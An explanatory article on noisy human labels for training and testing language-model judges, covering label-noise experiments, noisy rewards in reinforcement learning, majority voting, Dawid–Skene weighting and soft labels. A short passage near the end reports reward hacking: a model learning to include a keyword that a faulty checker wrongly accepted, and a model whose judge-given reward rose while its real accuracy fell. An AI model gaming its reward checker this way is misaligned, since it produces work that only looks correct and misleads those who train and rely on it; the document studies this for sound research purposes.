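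She can also check for memorisation directly. If 5% of her labels are wrong, a perfect judge would agree with 95% of them. A judge that agrees with 99% of its training labels but only 93% of new labels from the same people has probably memorised some of the errors. A judge that agrees with clearly more than 95% of the new labels is predicting some of the labellers' mistakes, so it must have learned a pattern in them.

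### Realistic errors and random flips

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how realistic and random label noise affect judges. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from reference texts. The judge must detect answers that the text doesn't support. Annotators labelled each sentence several times, and the majority verdicts served as clean labels.

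The researchers then made three noisy versions of the training labels, each with 15% errors:

- For "dissenting worker" noise, they picked an annotator at random and used all of that person's labels that contradicted the majority, adding more annotators if they needed them to reach 15%. This imitates a badly trained labeller.
- For "dissenting label" noise, they replaced majority verdicts with dissenting ones picked at random from all annotators, as if nobody had checked the labels.
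- For random flips, they reversed labels regardless of content.

They tested three ways of using the labels: fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, putting three labelled examples in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and having a tool rewrite that prompt. The table gives each detector's results on clean test labels, in percent.

| Training labels | Fine-tuned: F1 | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Three examples: F1 | Rewritten prompt: F1 |
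|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3 | 72.7 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Dissenting worker | 63.8 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Dissenting label | 63.2 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| Random flips | 63.1 | 73.2 | 68.7 | 65.6 |

The fine-tuned detector's accuracy fell by 2.9 and 4.3 points with the two realistic kinds of noise and did not fall with random flips, which is consistent with the theory. Contrary to the theory, its F1 fell by about the same amount with all three. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effects of realistic and random noise did not differ significantly, although they describe realistic noise as the harmful kind in their introduction. The noise had little effect on the detectors that used only a few labels in a prompt.

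This experiment is a weak test of the difference between the two kinds of noise. The margin of error on an accuracy of 70% would be about 1.6 points even if the test set included all 3,224 answers, and it included only some of them. The clean labels were probably not very clean either, since a single annotator was right about 77% of the time during training, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Some dissenting labels may therefore have corrected a mistaken majority. The researchers also chose the fine-tuned detector's cut-off to maximise F1, which would hide much of the harm from a shifted cut-off.

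Chen and colleagues also trained the detector on labels from a language model, which were right only 74.9% of the time. The detector's F1 was 64.3%, slightly higher than with the human or random noise, even though more of the labels were wrong. They cite earlier work on text classification, in which the language model BERT was robust to random noise but not to errors that depended on the text.

### The factor J in reinforcement learning

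In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more than the group's average. Most research on noisy rewards trains problem-solvers, which write an answer or a program for a checker to accept or reject. If the checker accepts wrong attempts with probability m and rejects correct ones with probability f, a correct attempt earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns m. The difference is

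J = 1 − m − f

which is also the factor that multiplies p in the label formula. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that ignores correctness. If J is negative, wrong attempts earn more than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this means for GRPO, a common training algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation σ. If b is the probability that the model gets a problem wrong, then in their simplest version b changes at the rate

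db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With a positive J, b therefore falls towards zero, and a smaller J only makes it fall more slowly. By their estimate, training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as long. At zero the model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse.

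They tested this on Python problems, with a Qwen model that solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They reversed the checker's verdicts at random, separately for each attempt, and trained the model five times with each combination of error rates.

| J | Wrong attempts accepted (m) | Correct attempts rejected (f) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
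| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction. The claim that noise affects only the speed of improvement is less certain, because Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data. By then, the models with a J of 0.3 had gained less than half as much as the one with clean rewards, and the experiment does not show whether they would have caught up. The results in the two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ, so J does not capture every effect of the noise. Accepting wrong attempts did more harm than rejecting correct ones, although the equation predicts that a model trained with no false rejections will eventually improve faster.

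Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which also changes the prediction. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, b settles at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found small losses when errors were redrawn each time a problem came up in training. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the rewards for all the model's attempts with a fixed probability. At probabilities up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0%, and at 30% it was two points below the clean run. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

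Reversing the rewards for a whole group of attempts does less damage than reversing them for the same share of single attempts. A whole-group reversal flips every comparison within the group, so if it happens with probability r, the average signal is 1 − 2r times the clean one. Reversing single attempts scrambles the ranking within the group. With 10% of rewards reversed, Plesner and colleagues recorded a best score of 89.1% for whole-group reversals and 86.4% for single ones, compared with 90.0% for clean rewards. The result for single attempts comes from only two runs.

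### Wrong answers that stay wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) contradicts earlier work that reported models learning well from entirely wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset from that work and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these, kept 12,769 problems with wrong references, and trained a Qwen mathematics model on mixtures of wrong and correct references.

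Compared with training on clean data, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The drop grew steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with no safe level of noise. Training stopped after three passes because further passes brought no improvement, so slower learning probably doesn't explain the gap.

Researchers found similar harm from human errors. They corrected 372 of 600 questions sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original sample were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one.

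One difference is that Rad and Plesner's teams redrew the errors during training, while Zhu and Kang attached each wrong answer to a problem permanently. Suppose the developer trains for ten passes with a 10% error rate. If she redraws the errors on every pass, a typical solution gets the wrong reward once and the right one nine times, and only about one solution in 7,000 gets the wrong reward in most passes. If the errors are fixed, 100 of her 1,000 solutions get the wrong reward every time. J is the same in both cases, but with fixed errors the model has ten chances to memorise each one.

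Results with corrected rewards fit this explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), models trained with either of two corrections performed nearly as well as models trained on clean rewards when the errors depended only on whether an attempt was correct. Zhu and Kang applied one of those corrections, with the true noise rate, to wrong answers that stayed fixed and found no consistent improvement.

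But persistence can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues also used wrong answers that stayed the same throughout training, and most of their models performed nearly as well with up to 30% wrong references as with clean ones. If some of those wrong references were actually right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang checked, the real noise was lower than the stated level. That would narrow the gap between the two studies but would not explain why Llama did worse at noise levels that had little effect on Qwen.

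*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes the conflict to another difference, the type of label error. Random reversals produce the mild results, and wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes produce the severe ones. The model already tends to give such an answer, so it earns the reward easily and training does little to move it toward the right one. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on wrong references than on clean ones.

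The choice of model also matters when rewards are reversed at random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for whole questions. A Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The two sides' results differ less at low noise than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. Errors that stay the same throughout training probably do more harm than errors that are redrawn, especially when they match what the model already predicts, but none of these experiments compared the two with the same model, task and noise rate.

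### From problem-solvers to judges

These experiments on noisy rewards all trained models to solve problems, so applying their results to judges is an inference. Dekoninck, Shao and their colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also did so, using another model's verdicts as labels. But it takes those verdicts as the standard, so it doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels.

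When a judge is rewarded for matching the label, a positive J does not guarantee that the right verdict earns more than the wrong one. On valid solutions, the right verdict earns 1 − f on average and the wrong one earns f, a difference of 1 − 2f. On invalid solutions, the difference is 1 − 2m. J is the average of these two differences, so it can be positive while one of them is negative. For example, if labellers miss 60% of flaws and raise false alarms on 5% of valid solutions, J is 0.35, but a judge that recognises an invalid solution earns more by accepting it. The developer therefore needs the false-alarm rate to be below 50%, and the miss rate to be below 50% for every kind of flaw she cares about.

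With m at 0.30 and f at 0.05, both differences are positive, but the difference is 0.9 on valid solutions and only 0.4 on invalid ones. When the judge is unsure, accepting a solution therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the solution has more than a 31% chance of being valid. The developer can't easily fix this with a new cut-off, because the reward favours giving the verdict with the higher expected reward every time. Running the judge repeatedly and counting its verdicts would then no longer reveal the underlying probability.

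A wrong label may also harm a judge more than a wrong reference answer harms a problem-solver. If none of a solver's attempts matches the wrong answer, they all get zero reward and the problem has no effect on training. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so whenever its attempts differ, a wrong label rewards the incorrect verdict. In the closest experiment, Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups of attempts, but a judge is trained on the same wrong label on every pass.

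The developer could settle the question for her own judge with her audited labels. She would train one copy on labels with 10% random errors that stay fixed, a second with errors redrawn on each pass, and a third with fixed errors placed on solutions that the untrained judge gets wrong. She would then compare all three with a copy trained on the audited labels, using solutions that an expert has checked. This would separate the effect of errors that persist across passes from the effect of errors that match the model's own mistakes.

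The judge's errors also matter if the judge later supplies the reward for training a proof writer. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, each of two language models replaced the program that ran the tests. With the larger one as judge, the model in training reached 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With the smaller one as judge, the model in training peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

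A proof writer can exploit a regular error more easily than a random one. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers with the keyword "python". The model learned to use the keyword, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model did not learn to exploit another false acceptance that worked only half the time. A judge that always accepts a misused theorem, because most of its labellers did, makes a regular error that a proof writer can exploit.

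## How many labels to collect and how to combine them

Adding a second or third label to a solution can correct one person's mistake by majority vote, but each extra label costs as much as a first label on a new solution. The better choice depends on how often labellers make mistakes, whether they make them on the same solutions, and whether the labels are for training or testing a judge.

### What a majority vote removes

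If an odd number K of people label an output independently, each with error rate e, the majority is wrong with probability

e_K = Σ C(K, i) eⁱ(1 − e)ᴷ⁻ⁱ

Here i is the number of wrong labels, which runs from (K + 1)/2 to K, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of K. For three labels the sum is 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

| One label wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
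|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Majority voting removes the largest share of errors when the labellers are already good, but soon few errors are left to remove. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) note in *Get Another Label?* that when labellers are right 90% of the time, using more than three labels adds little accuracy. If labellers are usually wrong, each added label makes the majority vote less accurate.

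*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to each class separately. For the running example's labellers, a majority vote of three would cut the miss rate from 10% to 2.8% and the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1%. About 12 of the 1,000 reference labels would still be wrong, 11 of them invalid solutions marked valid.

Voting helps less when errors cluster on hard solutions, such as those with the subtle flaws that most non-experts missed. If labellers err on 2.5% of 800 easy solutions and 40% of 200 hard ones, their overall error rate is 10%, and a majority vote of three leaves 7.2% of the labels wrong. If the errors were spread evenly across all the solutions, the same vote would leave 2.8% wrong. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which labellers always get some items right and always get the others wrong, so voting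 has no effect.

### A third label only after a split

When the first two labels agree, a third can't change the majority, so the developer should buy a third only when they disagree. At e = 10%, two labellers agree on 82% of the solutions, and she pays for an average of 2.18 labels per solution instead of three. The error rate is still 2.8%: both labellers are wrong on 1% of the solutions, and on another 1.8% the third labeller agrees with the one who was wrong. If disputed solutions are harder and the third labeller errs on 25% of them, the error rate rises to 5.5%.

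A more elaborate stopping rule is to keep collecting labels until one verdict leads by two. This is efficient when labellers are equally reliable and both classes and both kinds of error are equally common, because the chance that the winning verdict is right then depends only on its lead. If each labeller is right 90% of the time, a 2–0 majority is right 98.8% of the time. A 3–2 majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single label, because the other four labels cancel out.

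| Rule (e = 10%) | Labels per solution | Reference labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 10% |
| Third label after a split | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Stop when one verdict leads by two | 2.44 | 1.2% |
| Stop when three labels match | 3.32 | 0.9% |

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated a rule that stops collecting labels for an item based on the estimated confidence in its label. With five votes per item, 15,000 labels covered 3,000 items, and the majority vote was wrong on 0.86% of them. The paper reports that its rule labelled about 23% to 50% more data across its comparisons. If each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, stopping when three votes match would label about 51% more items than collecting five votes for each, so a developer can get much of this gain without a statistical model.

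### Spending 3,000 labels on a training set

Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 labels with an error rate of 10%.

| Plan | Solutions labelled | Wrong reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| One label each | 3,000 | 300 |
| Third label after a split | 1,376 | 39 |
| Three labels each | 1,000 | 28 |
| Five labels each | 600 | 5 |

As the last section showed, random errors at rate e multiply the information in a label by (1 − 2e)². The 3,000 single labels therefore carry as much information as 1,920 perfect ones, and the 1,376 adaptive labels carry as much as about 1,226. Single labels carry more information in total at every error rate below 50%, provided new solutions cost nothing.

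Sheng and colleagues include the cost of obtaining the unlabelled item. The single and adaptive plans are equally good at an error rate of 10% if obtaining a new solution costs about twice as much as labelling it, and at 20% if it costs about 0.8 times as much. A language model can write another solution for very little, so cost alone rarely justifies repeated labels in the running example. It could justify repeated labels if every new problem needed its own expert-written reference.

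The calculation also assumes that the judge averages over similar solutions. Wrong labels do more harm if the judge memorises them, and new solutions help less if it has already been trained on many similar ones. Experiments on training sets have therefore given different answers.

Sheng and colleagues used 12 datasets with two classes, reversed labels at random and trained decision trees, which classify items by a sequence of simple tests. They found that when labels were noisy, relabelling existing examples sometimes worked better than adding new ones, even if the new ones were free. Choosing which items to relabel generally worked better than relabelling everything. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled noise to images of handwritten digits and also found that repeated labels became more valuable as the noise increased.

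For fine-tuned language models, which are closer to a validity judge, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) argues against labelling every example several times, because that leaves too little data. Its best method was to hold back part of the labelling budget and use it to relabel examples where the trained model's prediction differed from the label. This matched or outperformed the alternatives on several language tasks. The developer might label 2,400 solutions once, train a judge, and use the other 600 labels on solutions where the judge's verdict differs from the label. This will not find label errors that the judge has learned to repeat.

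She can run a small comparison with the 1,000 solutions she already has. She would train one judge on a single label for each solution, and another on about 459 solutions with two labels each and a third when the first two disagree, so each judge would use 1,000 labels. Testing both judges on solutions checked by an expert would show which is better, although the answer could change with a larger budget.

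A developer with several labels per solution can merge them into one verdict or train on each label separately. Wei and colleagues compared these options on the same items, so their results don't show whether to collect repeated labels in the first place. In their theory, separate labels work better when the error rate is high or there are few labellers, and merged labels work better otherwise. The evidence from real annotators supports only part of this theory. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with an error rate below 10%, merging was significantly better. On CIFAR-10N, with an error rate of about 18% and three labels per image, separate labels reached 89.8% accuracy and majority votes 89.5%. Wei and colleagues count this as a win for separate labels, but they misread the significance test, whose p-value of 0.71 means that the difference could easily be due to chance.

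They also tested two small datasets that, like validity labels, have only two classes, and report that merging labels tended to work better on these. But with three labels per item and ordinary training, separate labels beat majority votes in three of four comparisons. The datasets have 569 and 1,000 items, too few to settle which method is better for two-class labels.

### Spending 3,000 labels on a test set

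Identifying the better of two judges is easier than labelling every test solution correctly. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, collecting one label each on as many items as possible gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and single labels were best in every case.

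Random label errors shrink the expected gap between two judges but don't reverse it. If one judge is two percentage points more accurate, single labels with a 10% error rate reduce the expected gap to 1.6 points, while three votes per solution reduce it to 1.9. But for the same number of labels, three votes leave a third as many test solutions, which makes the margin of error about 1.73 times as wide. Three votes can enlarge the expected gap by at most a factor of 1.5 compared with single labels, so they never make up for the wider margin.

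If two judges are 80% and 82% accurate and their errors are independent, one label on each of 3,000 solutions identifies the better judge about 94% of the time, compared with about 86% for three labels on each of 1,000 solutions. Dorner and Hardt leave the adaptive third label as an open question. In this example it would succeed about 90% of the time, and by the same calculation of gaps and margins, single labels do better at every error rate.

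They make exceptions when the developer needs a judge's exact accuracy, when unlabelled items are expensive, and when label errors favour the worse judge. The last exception matters for validity judges, because a judge trained on the same labellers' verdicts may have learned their mistakes. Suppose two judges disagree on 300 test solutions, with the better one right on 160 and the worse one on 140. If labels are 75% accurate where the better judge is right and 90% accurate where the worse one is, they will match the worse judge 166 times and the better one 134 times. Taking the majority of three independent labels per solution would only narrow this to 161 against 139.

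Solutions the judges agree on can't affect the comparison, so an expert could correct the result by reading only the 300 disputed solutions instead of all 1,000.

Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels per item on a small initial sample, to find ambiguities in the task before finalizing the instructions. The developer needs such a sample anyway to estimate the label error rate.

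### Weighting votes with Dawid–Skene

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best labeller in the group. Sheng and colleagues examine three labellers with accuracies p − d, p and p + d. If these are 70%, 80% and 90%, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, barely more often than the best labeller. If one labeller is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 88.9% of the time.

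The remedy is to weight each vote by the labeller's reliability. If a labeller's errors are equally common in both directions, the correct weight is

w = ln((1 − e)/e)

A labeller's log-odds weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy and 0.85 at 70%. Two labellers with 70% accuracy have a combined weight of about 1.7, so one with 95% accuracy outvotes them. It would take four to overrule the more accurate labeller.

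The weights depend on error rates that the developer usually doesn't know. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating them from the votes alone in 1979:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional true label.
2. Compare each labeller's verdicts with the provisional labels to estimate her error table, meaning her miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. Estimate the share π of invalid outputs too.
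3. Calculate the odds that each output is valid. Start from (1 − π)/π, multiply by (1 − f)/m for every "valid" vote and by f/(1 − m) for every "invalid" vote, using each voter's own rates.
4. Re-estimate the error tables and π, counting an output with a 70% chance of being valid as 0.7 of a valid output and 0.3 of an invalid one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat label the same large set of solutions, half of them valid. Ann is right 95% of the time, Ben and Cat are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The estimates then change as follows.

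| Round | Ann's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cat's | Chance that Ann is right when both contradict her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The calculation starts with majority votes, which overrate Ben and Cat. It gradually shifts weight to Ann because Ben and Cat each contradict the other two labellers more often than she does.

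Using separate miss and false-alarm rates also gives a labeller's two verdicts different weights. In the running example, a "valid" vote has a weight of ln(0.98/0.10) = 2.28, and an "invalid" vote has a weight of ln(0.90/0.02) = 3.81. The "invalid" vote counts for more because these labellers rarely reject a valid solution.

Combining labels using each person's estimated error rates requires enough verdicts from each person. If someone has labelled only eight invalid solutions and missed the flaw in one, her miss rate could be from under 1% to over 50%. With so few labels per person, a plain vote or one shared error table for everyone is safer.

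Correlated errors are more dangerous. If Ben and Cat consulted the same chatbot and always gave the same verdict, that verdict would win every vote. Dawid–Skene would estimate their accuracy at 100% and Ann's at 68%.

Dawid–Skene can also choose the wrong answer when most labellers are usually wrong. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated one labeller who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. On four-choice science questions, a model trained on Dawid–Skene labels reached 26.7% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for one trained on all the raw labels. Competent validity labellers should not be this inaccurate overall, but they can still be wrong most of the time about one kind of subtle flaw.

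When labellers have similar accuracy, weighting their labels makes little difference. Wei and colleagues found no significant difference between majority voting and a weighted method of this type on their two image datasets with real annotators.

### Learning reliability while training the judge

Dawid–Skene needs several labels for at least some outputs and fixes the reference labels before training starts. Ghiasvand and colleagues designed REALM to estimate each labeller's reliability during training, by comparing her labels with the model's own predictions. It can therefore use reliability even when every output has only one label. For a validity judge, its formula is

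P(label = y) = βq_y + (1 − β)/2

where q_y is the probability that the judge gives to verdict y, and β is the labeller's reliability, between 0 and 1. The formula treats her as giving a verdict drawn from the judge's probabilities with probability β, and as tossing a coin otherwise. Training adjusts the judge and every labeller's β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

A label has less influence on the judge if the judge gives it a low probability, especially if the labeller is unreliable. If the judge gives "invalid" a probability of 5% and a labeller marks the solution invalid, her label has 47% of its usual influence when her reliability β is 0.9, and 2% when β is 0.2.

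Ghiasvand and colleagues compared REALM with ordinary training, majority votes and Dawid–Skene on four datasets with real human labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model.

| Dataset | One label: ordinary | One label: REALM | Several: majority | Several: Dawid–Skene | Several: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
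| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity (film reviews) | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

The gains on the first three datasets are probably larger than most developers would see, because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels for each dataset. Even so, REALM brought no gain on GoEmotions, because its annotators were trained and similarly reliable. A developer who has screened her labellers should expect a result closer to the one on GoEmotions.

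In simulations, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by five percentage points on average. The largest gain, 50 points, came on a two-choice test where two of the three simulated labellers were wrong 90% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to give the wrong answer, so this gain is weak evidence of how much REALM helps when labellers are merely careless.

REALM also estimates reliability worst on two-choice tasks. On that test, with the medium-sized model, it assigned a β of only 0.28 to a labeller who was right 90% of the time, when the formula implies 0.8. With a poorly chosen learning rate for β, the model's accuracy was about 42% instead of 66%. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies reliability only weakly when there are two possible verdicts. They also haven't tested it on models with more than 780 million parameters.

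A single β per labeller is also a problem for proofs because it can't represent someone who misses many flaws but rarely raises a false alarm, or someone reliable in algebra but not in geometry. If most labellers miss a subtle flaw, an expert who keeps objecting to it will look unreliable. Before relying on the learned β values, the developer should compare them with each labeller's results on flaws confirmed by an expert.

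REALM makes most sense when a large crowd of uneven quality provides one label per solution. With two or three screened labellers, collecting a third label whenever the first two disagree is simpler and easier to check.

### Ties and outputs that no vote can settle

An odd number of labels avoids ties, but the developer may only be able to afford two. Breaking ties at random, as Ghiasvand and colleagues did for their majority votes, ignores which verdict is more likely to be right. In the running example, about 72 of the 96 ties come from invalid solutions that one labeller passed, so if she needs a single verdict for a tie, "invalid" is right about three times in four. She could also train the judge on the roughly 75% probability that the solution is invalid.

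A two-to-one vote for "valid" is suspect for the same reason. In the running example, three labellers would be expected to produce 45 such votes, about 11 of them on invalid solutions. If the judge will supply rewards for training a proof writer, an expert should read all 45 solutions before they enter the training set as valid.

A researcher who can buy more labels can collect them in pairs. If the first two labels for a solution match, she accepts them. If they differ, she asks two more people and takes the majority label, sending any 2–2 tie to an expert along with the labellers' reasons. At an error rate of 10% per label, this takes an average of 2.36 labels per solution. Out of every 1,000 solutions, about 12 end up with the wrong label and about 32 go to the expert.

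No voting rule is enough by itself to identify an open case, where either label is defensible, because the first two labellers will often give the same label by chance. If any labeller marks a solution as defensible either way, the expert should therefore decide it instead of the vote.

A specific objection should also stop the vote. If one labeller writes that step 4 divides by a quantity that could be zero, someone has to check that step, even if three others voted "valid" without mentioning it.

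## Training on the spread of labels instead of one verdict

If two of three labellers accept a solution, a majority vote records "valid" and discards the third opinion. The developer can preserve the disagreement by training the judge on a soft label, a target between 0 and 1. She first has to decide whether that number means the share of labellers who accept the solution or the probability that the solution is valid, because the two often differ widely.

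### The soft-label loss

For a target t, and a judge that gives "valid" a probability of q, the loss is

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

This loss has the same form as the average loss on noisy labels, so it is smallest when q equals t. If t is 0.67, the loss is 0.64 when q is 0.67 and 1.03 when q is 0.95.

Many papers subtract the part of this loss that no judge could avoid. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

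KL = t log(t/q) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − q))

The subtracted part doesn't depend on the judge, so training works the same way with either formula. KL is easier to read as a score because a perfect match gives 0.

### Vote share and the probability of validity

If two of three labellers vote "valid", the vote share is 0.67. Suppose the solution has one true label, each labeller has an independent 10% chance of error, and valid and invalid solutions are equally common. The "invalid" vote cancels one "valid" vote, and the remaining "valid" vote has a 90% chance of being right, so the probability that the solution is valid is 0.90.

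The last column of the table uses the running example's rates instead: a miss rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 40% of solutions invalid.

| Votes for "valid" | Vote share | Probability of validity (e = 10%, even prior) | Probability of validity (running example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

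In the running example, about 98 of the 1,000 solutions would receive one "valid" vote and two "invalid" votes. Fewer than 1% of those solutions are valid, but a judge trained on vote shares would learn to give each of them a one-in-three chance of being valid.

More votes can widen the gap between the vote share and the probability that a solution is valid. If 20 of 30 labellers accept a solution, the vote share is still 0.67, but if each labeller errs independently 10% of the time, the probability of validity is almost exactly 1. Under those assumptions, ten or more labellers would reject a valid solution less than once in 2,000 cases, so a split like this is a reason to doubt the error model and find out what the labellers disagree about.

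The probability that an output is valid is a better training target for a judge of correctness than the share of labellers who voted it valid, because a labeller who overlooks a sign error has made a mistake, not shown that the sign is debatable. The vote share is better when validity is contestable, such as whether an explanation is convincing, because the judge should then predict the spread of opinion. A developer who has both kinds of output can use the audit of disagreements to choose the target for each one.

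An error model can erase real disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the Dawid–Skene algorithm to two datasets of conversations that many people had rated safe or unsafe. The algorithm assigned more than 99% probability to a single verdict on 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It explained the split votes by estimating that labellers recognise a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, little better than chance. If people hold different views of safety, these estimates count differences of opinion as errors. Kohli scored the results against the raw vote shares, so the experiment shows how far the algorithm's output diverges from those shares but not which is right.

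### What 100 labels per item show

Kohli's main experiment tests whether vote shares make a better training target than majority verdicts. It uses ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 pairs and tested it on 467 others, running each configuration five times.

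| Training target | Accuracy | KL from human votes | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing (best of five settings in each column) | 77.5% | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Vote shares | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, and the 0.9-point difference between training on vote shares and training on majority verdicts is not statistically significant. The last column gives the correlation between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the model's probabilities, which shows whether the model is most uncertain about the items on which people disagree most. Entropy is zero when all the votes, or all the probability, fall on one verdict and highest when they are spread evenly.

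Training on vote shares raised accuracy more for models that started out weaker at the task. RoBERTa, another language model, reached 78.4% accuracy with vote shares and 74.7% with majority verdicts. A version of DeBERTa with no earlier training on such sentence pairs reached 73.9% and 68.4%, respectively. Training on vote shares may therefore change a judge's accuracy, but it more consistently improves the judge's match to human uncertainty.

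Softer targets could account for some of the improvement even without information about how people voted. Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which takes a fixed fraction α of the probability from the chosen verdict and spreads it equally over all the verdicts. With two verdicts and α = 0.2, a "valid" label becomes a 0.9 probability of "valid", and an "invalid" label becomes a 0.1 probability. Label smoothing needs no extra annotation, but it softens obvious and disputed cases by the same amount.

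Label smoothing brought the model's average probabilities closer to the votes but didn't help it identify disputed items. At five settings from 0.05 to 0.5, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human uncertainty stayed between 0.446 and 0.489. On the most disputed third of items, only the strongest smoothing matched the votes better than soft labels did, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the clearest third, its KL divergence was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 for soft labels.

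Training on vote shares also worked better than training on majority verdicts when the model was tested against people whose votes weren't in the training labels. When Kohli trained on 80 people's votes and tested on the other 20's, the correlation was 0.577 for vote shares and 0.425 for majority verdicts.

### How many votes a soft label needs

Few projects can afford 100 labels per item. Kohli repeated the training with random subsets of the votes and measured how much of the improvement over training on majority verdicts remained.

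| Labels per item | Share of the KL improvement | Share of the improvement in uncertainty correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

A judge's match to the annotators' votes, measured by KL divergence, levels off at about ten labels per item, while ranking items by uncertainty requires 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular verdict, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Ranking items by uncertainty also requires good estimates of the probabilities of less popular verdicts.

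The thresholds may differ for validity labels. On one of the safety datasets, which has only two verdicts, three labels gave 90% of the improvement in KL and 62% of the improvement in correlation. Kohli also used all 100 votes on the validation items to choose which version of each model to keep, so a project with three labels on every item might do worse. The number of items stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would be better to spend the money on labelling more items.

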